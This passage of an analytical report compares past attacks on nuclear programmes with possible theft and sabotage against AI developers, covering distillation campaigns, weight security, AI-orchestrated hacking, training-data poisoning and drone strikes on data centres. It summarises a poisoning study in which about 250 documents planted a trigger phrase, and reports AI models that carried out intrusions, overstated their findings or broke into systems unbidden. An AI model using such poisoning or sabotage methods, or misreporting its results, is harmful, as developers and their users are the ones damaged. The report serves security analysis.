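The sabotage made a German reactor less likely, and Germany never got one running. It probably did not prevent a German bomb, because the German army had given up on building one in time for the war before the first commandos set out. The Allies did not know this and had good reason to fear a German bomb. They lost lives attacking a programme that was much further from success than they thought.

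### Osirak

Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known and most disputed attack on a nuclear facility. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Israel's leaders believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iran attacked the reactor in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

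Few historians doubt that Iraq's nuclear programme grew after the raid. Horschig writes that the raid "triggered a nuclear weapons program where one did not exist previously". The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached much the same conclusion in 2011 from Iraqi sources. She argues that Iraq's scientists had been moving towards the option of a bomb without firm direction from the country's leaders, and that the government committed itself to a secret weapons programme only after the raid. An Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected said that the staff rose from 400 to 7,000, though his figures may be exaggerated.

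Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam would probably have sought a bomb anyway, and that Israel removed his most advanced means of getting one. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France, which had been a critical supplier, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the attack. Iraq resorted to enriching uranium with inefficient equipment, and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Horschig attributes this mainly to Iraq's poor technology and domestic problems. But the raid was one reason Iraq had to rely on poor technology, so she may underestimate its effect.

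Nobody can say with confidence how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because that depends on what Iraq could have done with a French reactor under inspection. The effect on secrecy is clearer, since a government that has lost a visible plant has good reason to hide the next one. In 1991, American bombers missed some of Iraq's nuclear facilities because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were.

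### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas fast to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Stuxnet altered their speed and hid this from the operators, so the machines broke down without an obvious cause. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created it to slow Iran's nuclear programme without a bombing campaign. Neither government has officially admitted this.

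The evidence of damage from Stuxnet is mostly indirect. IAEA inspectors saw that Iran was removing an unusual number of centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used the inspectors' reports to estimate that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of them.

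Estimates of the delay differ far more. According to the New York Times, American officials privately put it at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that there was little evidence of any real setback, since Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the same period. The American government had an interest in believing the operation had worked, and a delay of some months fits the public record better.

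A small security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while examining computers in Iran that kept restarting. Specialists elsewhere then analysed the code and worked out from the equipment it searched for that Natanz was the target. By that autumn Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran.

Horschig thinks Stuxnet backfired because it encouraged Iran to press on. She finds that cyber operations can disrupt a nuclear programme while they stay hidden, but rarely stop it, and usually succeed only alongside conventional weapons. The defence analyst Dino Garner is more positive in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, arguing that Stuxnet imposed costs and delays on Iran without the political consequences of an air raid. He is right at least about the consequences, since Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet even after the attack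 became public.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Bombing did far more damage to Iran's programme than Stuxnet had, and it left outsiders knowing far less about what remained. Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Their strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to inspectors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper. Israel also killed nuclear scientists. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of US-Iranian talks ended without a deal, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear sites.

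Both governments said they were keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon, which Iran denies wanting. The case for the second war is harder to follow. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, most experts thought Iran was still years away from a weapon. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, also gave other reasons, including that Israel was about to attack anyway and Iran would have retaliated against the United States.

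There are signs of a substantial delay to Iran's nuclear programme. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. But Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, says in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage may delay Iran by no more than another two or three years, because it still has the staff, the knowledge and most of the equipment it would need. Garner, who wants to follow the bombing with a long covert campaign, agrees that force alone is not enough.

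In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that strikes on Iran were unlikely to work because Iran had spread its facilities out, might have secret ones, and had the skilled people to rebuild quickly. Iran has gone sixteen months without visibly rebuilding, which so far counts against the last reason. Their worry about secret facilities looks better founded. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were going to visit it the next day, when the bombing started, and they still don't know exactly where it is.

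The IAEA also cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is or how much is left. Before the first strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons need. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost every day, but since June 2025 Iran has not let them into any of the sites bombed that month.

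Iran's president signed a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September, an agreement let inspectors back into some undamaged facilities. European governments then restored UN sanctions, and in November Iran declared the agreement over. A year later, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Iran's parliament had bills ready for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran renounced nuclear weapons, and was waiting for the country's leaders to decide. These events don't prove that Iran is building a weapon, but if it were, other governments would now find it much harder to tell.

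### Two attacks on China that never came

President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb enough to consider attacking China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann records that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. In July 1963, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union might cooperate against the programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. China tested its first bomb the following month.

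American officials thought the military toll of an attack would be too high. A State Department study also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, both judgements reduced the pressure to attack. The study's conclusion proved more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first nuclear test.

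The Soviet Union considered its own attack in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. American officials let Moscow know that they would not welcome one. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders intended to attack or only wanted to frighten China into talks, which opened in October.

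By 1969 China had a few nuclear weapons but little ability to reach Moscow with them. It also had an enormous army on a long border with the Soviet Union, so the Soviet decision not to attack doesn't show how much a small arsenal deters by itself. Soviet officials did discuss an attack, even though China already had the bomb.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

Some of the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identify exist between the United States and China: the two fought in Korea in the 1950s, their interests diverge, and China is authoritarian. Fuhrmann adds that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target, even though several democracies built or considered building the bomb. If that pattern held, the United States would be more likely to attack China over AI than the reverse. But the pattern is weak evidence, because a handful of states carried out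 most of the strikes, against their own enemies.

AI projects most resemble nuclear weapons programmes in their physical infrastructure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that rivals can probably see and sabotage one another's AI projects fairly easily at present, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips. Like a hall full of centrifuges, a building full of chips is expensive, slow to replace and hard to hide. But Iraq and Syria each had one main chokepoint when Israel attacked, whereas Fuhrmann lists six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have had to destroy. AI development in both leading countries looks more like Iran's programme, because it is spread across several developers and many sites.

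Delays matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. A delay of two or three years is a modest gain from a war if the target still wants the bomb afterwards. The American lead over China in AI is only a matter of months, so even a delay as short as the one the Allies gained by bombing the heavy-water plant could matter. That would make attacks more tempting, provided that the attacker could slow the whole country and not just one company.

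Timing would also be a problem for an attacker. Horschig notes that the most successful attacks on nuclear programmes came well before the threat was imminent. Evidence of a threat is usually weakest at that stage, as it was with the German bomb.

Civilian status is unlikely to protect AI facilities. Osirak was attacked although it was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the power station that Iran was building at Bushehr. Dual use would also make it hard for an attacker or a defender to prove whether an AI facility was part of a weapons programme. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set the limit at 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade. No comparable number separates a commercial AI model from a military one.

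Governments ran the nuclear programmes in these cases, and a government can agree to give up a programme as part of a deal. In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities but instead reached a deal that held for some years. An attack on a private AI company might mainly help its competitors, and the company's government might be unable or unwilling to make those competitors stop. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved in AI as it gains strategic importance, which would make AI programmes more like the nuclear ones.

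A more serious problem with the parallel is that software can be copied. Iran's enriched uranium may have survived the destruction of the plants that made it, but an enemy could in principle find and remove the only stock. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several countries, and if it has published them, anyone may have a copy. Bombing a data centre could therefore delay the next model but leave the owner with the current one, although the owner would still need working chips to run it.

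According to Fuhrmann, Iraq is the only state to have attacked the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed country. It fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991 and missed. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but none were carried out. Covert operations have gone further. Horschig's examples include Russian hacking of American nuclear laboratories and alleged US interference with North Korean missile tests before launch. This record suggests that if the United States or China ever attacks the other's AI programme, it will start with cyber attacks rather than air strikes.

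## Cyber theft and sabotage against AI developers

Most of the known cyber conflict over AI consists of copying. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of taking enormous numbers of answers from American models, and a jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents. Sabotage of AI developers is largely hypothetical, but accidents and attacks in other industries give some idea of how long the damage would last.

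### What a thief could want

A copy of a model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief could run the model and retrain it to drop its safeguards. But the thief would have only that one model, while its developer would go on to build the next.

Training methods could be worth more in the long run. They include the software that coordinates tens of thousands of chips, the procedures for preparing data, and the results of failed experiments, which help a rival avoid repeating them. Employees need access to much of this to do their jobs, so a company cannot simply block access to it.

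The outputs used for distillation are the easiest thing to get because developers sell them. The most useful answers include the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before it replies. Distillation can use a small number of answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and made 10,750 examples for retraining one of Alibaba's models. However, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a developer still needs advanced chips.

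### Leaks and insiders

The best-known losses of model weights were leaks by people who had legitimate access. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older Mistral model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied discussions of the company's technology. The hacker, whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual, did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models.

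The clearest court case concerns training methods. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese AI companies. He also founded Shanghai Zhisuan, a start-up that developed software for training AI models. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, and that prosecutors had not shown he meant to use them to benefit his company or China.

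A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Economic espionage, unlike ordinary theft of trade secrets, requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The case is therefore good evidence of how much one employee can take, but for now it does little to show that the Chinese state was behind the theft.

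The American government has still treated the case as part of a national rivalry. In October 2026 it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including the start-up investor MiraclePlus, which denies having invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

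### The accusations of distillation

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

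The numbers grew quickly. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the company blamed seven Chinese developers for further campaigns and gave totals for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
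| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba's total alone is more than nine times the February figure for three companies. The ranking is a little misleading because the periods differ. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also alleges that the two other companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, got Claude's answers through intermediaries. It says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations, and MiniMax probably set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect what passed through it.

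Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own, and saved exchanges to train their own models. The requests included surveillance data from a user who probably belonged to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, the two Chinese companies gave Chinese and Russian secrets to an American company while copying its model.

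The American government made its own accusation in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model, because it leaves out the value of the copied data. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In November, a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and added that American firms were helping to supply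 Chinese developers with training data.

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and that Washington wants to protect a monopoly. The ministry offered to discuss AI with the United States but promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

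The ministry's countercharge has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic describes fake identities and stolen payment cards. American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission, which weakens their moral case but does not make the fraud more acceptable.

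The evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale is fairly strong. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in making the accusation, but Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers and other companies had seen the same actors on their systems. The agencies should have been more careful in their advisory, which lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later in 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away, among the models Moonshot distilled.

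The case against the Chinese government is weaker, because it may have known about distillation without ordering it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to spread AI through industry but does not tell companies to distil American models. NDTV also reports that Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which suggests they were not following a state plan with clear instructions.

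### How well developers guard their weights

Anyone with an account can collect a model's outputs, but stealing its weights should require getting past a developer's internal security. In 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, proposed five security levels, defined by the attackers that each should probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops a professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt.
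- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
- Level 5 stops the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them.

Nevo and colleagues intended the highest security level, Level 5, to defend against an operation with up to a thousand experts, several years and as much as $1 billion. They thought that no company could reach Level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

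Developers have made only limited claims about their security since then. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. It explicitly excluded states that use sophisticated methods to target it specifically, which are the attackers that matter most in an AI race. A company has good reason not to publish its exact weaknesses, so outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed. Unless a developer has made large improvements in private, a determined major power could probably steal its model weights.

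### Whether theft calms a race or inflames it

Theft could make a race safer by helping the trailing country stay close to the leader. In the worked example of a declining state, a large and sudden decline led to war, while a small one did not. A country that can copy its rival's best work has less reason to expect a large decline. Burdette and Demelash's work also suggests that fear of a lasting lead raises the risk of attack, and a lead will not last if rivals can steal the work behind it.

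However, theft also makes the leader less secure, and Burdette and Demelash consider a leader defending its monopoly on AGI the more likely attacker. A leader that sees its advantage disappearing might also cut corners on safety because it no longer has time to pause. Models that spread through theft may also be more dangerous. According to Anthropic, the safeguards that limit misuse of Claude do not carry over to a model distilled from it.

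How much copying affects either side depends on how much of China's progress comes from it. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. IFP roughly estimates that distillation closes about half of a 13-month gap. This is closer to the official's view, because the remaining half is about as long as the actual American lead. Distillation also tends to keep the follower behind. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

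A follower that stays within a few months of the leader by copying is probably less frightened than one that has fallen far behind, and it is still no immediate threat to the leader. The danger could grow if the leader suddenly stopped the copying. By IFP's figures, China might then expect to fall about six months further behind, just as the United States was tightening its chip controls. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because copying at scale also requires chips. If the United States cut off both copying and chips at once, Beijing could see it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

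Stealing model weights would provoke more anger than distillation. The leader would lose months of advantage in a day and would know that a foreign intelligence service had been inside its systems, perhaps without knowing what else the intruders had done. The dispute over distillation has so far led to public accusations, diplomatic complaints and threats of countermeasures. In July 2026, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

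### What AI-run hacking adds

AI could reduce the human work needed for both theft and sabotage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

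Security researchers were sceptical because Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would have let others check its account, the attackers relied heavily on widely available tools, and only a handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or secrets that were already public. The percentage is also a poor measure of how good the attack was, because a program can carry out nine-tenths of an attack that fails.

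Later cases make the general claim more believable. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, working in the same way. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic linked to the state-backed hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI to check whether security products detected its tools and to rebuild those that were detected. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian and European officials and drone makers, and it stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. This time Anthropic published technical traces for some of its cases, though most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic itself.

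These changes also make attribution harder. Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible, but Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable. An AI company could therefore blame a rival government for a criminal's attack, or mistake a government's attack for a criminal's. AI agents have also broken into outside systems that nobody told them to attack, so an intrusion may not have been ordered by anyone.

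The best independent measurement so far of AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks is the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, in which the most capable American models completed most of an attack on a simulated company. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is better evidence of how much labour AI can save an attacker than of whether an attack on a well-guarded AI developer would succeed. Developers can also use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

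American developers have restricted their strongest models partly for this reason. Anthropic keeps its Mythos models from the general public, and gives Fable, the best model it sells openly, extra safeguards against hacking. There is some evidence that the safeguards work. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. But the NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3. The restrictions also may not keep such abilities scarce for long. Ruberry reports that Anthropic has warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 already rivals Mythos at hacking.

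### Sabotaging a training run

The American accusations against Chinese developers concern copying rather than sabotage, and there appears to be no publicly known case of a state sabotaging the training of a frontier model. This is only modestly reassuring, because a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, or recognise it and keep quiet. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges for months before anyone outside the operation identified it.

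Ordinary faults are common in AI training. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and 419 were unexpected. A saboteur could disguise an attack as one of these faults. But Meta's system still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, because developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and restart from it after a failure. Crashing a run would therefore delay it by hours or days, unless the attacker could also destroy the saved copies or keep causing new failures.

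#### Corrupted data

Poisoned data could cause a longer delay, because the training would appear to be going well. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. In each case, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

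The experiment's headline number may not apply to real sabotage. Souly and colleagues did not know whether the pattern would continue in frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish on cue is also a simple fault, and a saboteur might need many more poisoned documents to make a model write subtly flawed code or do worse research. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's filters, and the effect would have to survive later training.

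A developer that noticed the fault early could remove the documents and return to an earlier copy of the model, losing days or weeks. In the worst case, the developer would discover it at the end and have to repeat the run, which could take several months. A hidden fault might do further damage by creating mistrust, since a developer that found one would have to check for others before releasing anything.

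The American government has already recommended a mild form of this against companies that distil. The September advisory urges developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect a distillation campaign, to make the copied data less valuable. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists milder options, such as giving correct information in an inconsistent style, but also says that developers can change their answers without notice once they have confirmed a malicious campaign. A company is entitled to protect its product, but the altered answers are meant to make the Chinese model worse, and a Chinese developer that discovered them might well call this sabotage.

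#### Insiders

Insiders can get around many of the defences against outsiders. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. Online reports claimed that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, a little over $1 million. Nobody has suggested that a foreign government was involved.

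If ByteDance's account is accurate, the incident did little to slow the company as a whole. A senior engineer working for a foreign state could do more damage, perhaps weeks or months' worth, by introducing many small faults. Requiring a second person to approve important changes and recording who made each change would make this harder. The saboteur would also lose a valuable position as soon as the company found out, so an intelligence service with someone inside a leading developer might prefer to keep stealing.

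#### Chips, power and cooling

A cyberattack on chip production would mainly delay future models, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. An accident in August 2018 gives a rough idea of the delay. A virus spread through the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, after staff installed software on a new machine without checking it properly. TSMC took about three days to recover, and at first expected to lose about 3 per cent of that quarter's revenue. A deliberate attack that damaged equipment or ruined many unfinished chips could delay supplies by months, because an advanced chip takes months to make. It would also hurt companies worldwide, probably including the attacker's own.

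Cyber attacks on power supplies have usually caused only brief outages. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack the United States later attributed to Russian military intelligence. Power returned within hours, partly because engineers could operate the equipment by hand. A similar attack on a data centre would probably delay training by a few days at most, since the developer could resume from a saved copy of the model. If overheating or electrical faults destroyed equipment, the delay could last weeks or months, depending on whether the developer had spare parts or room at another site. Large American developers use several sites, but the biggest training runs need so many chips together that moving a run at short notice might be impossible.

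Help Net Security describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories in which two rival countries each build up their own computing power, electricity, water, data and workforce while trying to degrade the other's. The model has no numerical simulation, so it cannot be used to estimate how long an attack would delay a country. The estimates of delay here are rough and are based on how other systems have recovered from accidents and attacks.

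### What four months would be worth

Suppose one country is six months ahead and both are advancing at the same speed. An attack that sets the leader back four months still leaves it two months ahead. To take the lead, the follower would need a second successful attack, against a target that was now on its guard. If each attempt had an even chance of working, the follower could expect to gain only two months on average from the first attack.

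The gain shrinks further if the leading country has several strong developers. If the victim's closest domestic competitor is one month behind it, the country loses only one month, and its lead is still five months. Retaliation could also cancel the gain. If each country's attack sets the other back four months, the lead returns to six months and both countries are more hostile.

For a follower, stealing the weights of the leader's best model would usually be better than sabotage. The theft would erase a six-month lead at once. If the follower then advanced at two-thirds of the leader's speed because it had fewer chips, it would take 18 months to fall six months behind again. Sabotage makes more sense for a country that is ahead and has little to steal, or for one that thinks its rival is about to cross an irreversible threshold. A country facing such a threshold might think even a four-month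 delay worth a serious risk, since it would give it time to negotiate or catch up.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how theft might lead to sabotage. In the story, the American company OpenBrain builds Agent-2, an AI that greatly speeds up its own research. China's leading developer, DeepCent, is falling behind, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights. An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the unusual transfer, but too late to stop it. The American government concludes that China was responsible and sends military and intelligence staff to strengthen the company's security.

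The president also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved much of its computing power into a single isolated zone and improved its security. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. American officials later draw up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres in case cyberattacks are not enough.

In this story, the theft brings China closer and makes the United States more determined to stay ahead. Later in 2027, the fear that DeepCent is only about two months behind becomes an argument against slowing down for safety. The sequence is plausible, but it is fiction, not evidence of how governments would behave. In reality, the United States has so far responded to alleged distillation with public accusations and diplomatic complaints, and to the theft from Google with a prosecution and sanctions. Such restraint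 would be harder to maintain if model weights were stolen, particularly from a model that the American government considered as important as a weapon.

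## Physical attacks on data centres

In 2026, drones and missiles hit data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia during two wars that were not fought over AI. The damage lasted much longer than that from most known cyberattacks. A backup of a model is of little use if the chips needed to run it have been destroyed.

### Why large sites are exposed

Connor Martin, a national security specialist, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centres are vulnerable to attack because they are large, fixed in place and reliant on several systems working together. The loss of cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline even if the chips are undamaged, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

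Project Rainier, the 751-megawatt site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, has computing power equal to about 471,000 high-end processors. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, puts the cost of each gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more, largely because of the chips. At that rate, a site of Rainier's size would cost at least $37 billion. After an attack, its owner could not easily move the surviving machines into a spare building. The densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling, and Help Net Security notes that older data centres cannot run such equipment without rebuilding.

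### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after Israel and the United States went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon cloud-computing data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The attacks damaged buildings, cut off power and started fires, and the water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. Banking apps and business services in the region stopped working.

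Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the targeted data centres supported enemy intelligence activities, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) holds Washington partly responsible for making the Gulf's data centres serve the US military as well as commercial customers.

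On 3 March, Amazon expected to need at least a day to restore power and connectivity, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026). By 30 April, its forecast had grown to several months. A second group of Amazon facilities in Bahrain failed that month, and later in the war Iran fired cruise missiles at the Bahrain site.

On 15 September, Amazon said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE. Customers can spread their data over several zones, each a cluster of one or more data centres, so that a fire or flood in one does not stop their work. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. Most customers had moved their data elsewhere in time.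 Amazon had run out of ways to recover data stored only in Bahrain, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, almost a year after the first strike.

Iran and the United States between them struck at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to a CNN report relayed by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

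### The threat to Stargate

In late March, the Revolutionary Guards listed 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology companies and G42, the Emirati firm in charge of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. Iran then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre project, but did not attack it. Iran's reasons for holding back are not public.

The danger has still affected the campus. By mid-September, OpenAI had not signed a lease, although officials had announced it as the first tenant in May 2025. The UAE is considering spreading the campus over several sites and putting some of it underground. It is unclear how much of this is due to the threat and how much to the strikes on Amazon. Other companies have been less cautious. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that construction on more than $100 billion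 of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs.

Iran renewed its threats in October and November, this time as a warning against further American attacks. Mohsen Rezaei, its top security official, told CNN that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet". Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that he gave no evidence that Iran could do such damage, and that the American AI industry does not rely only on the Middle East.

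### Russia and Ukraine

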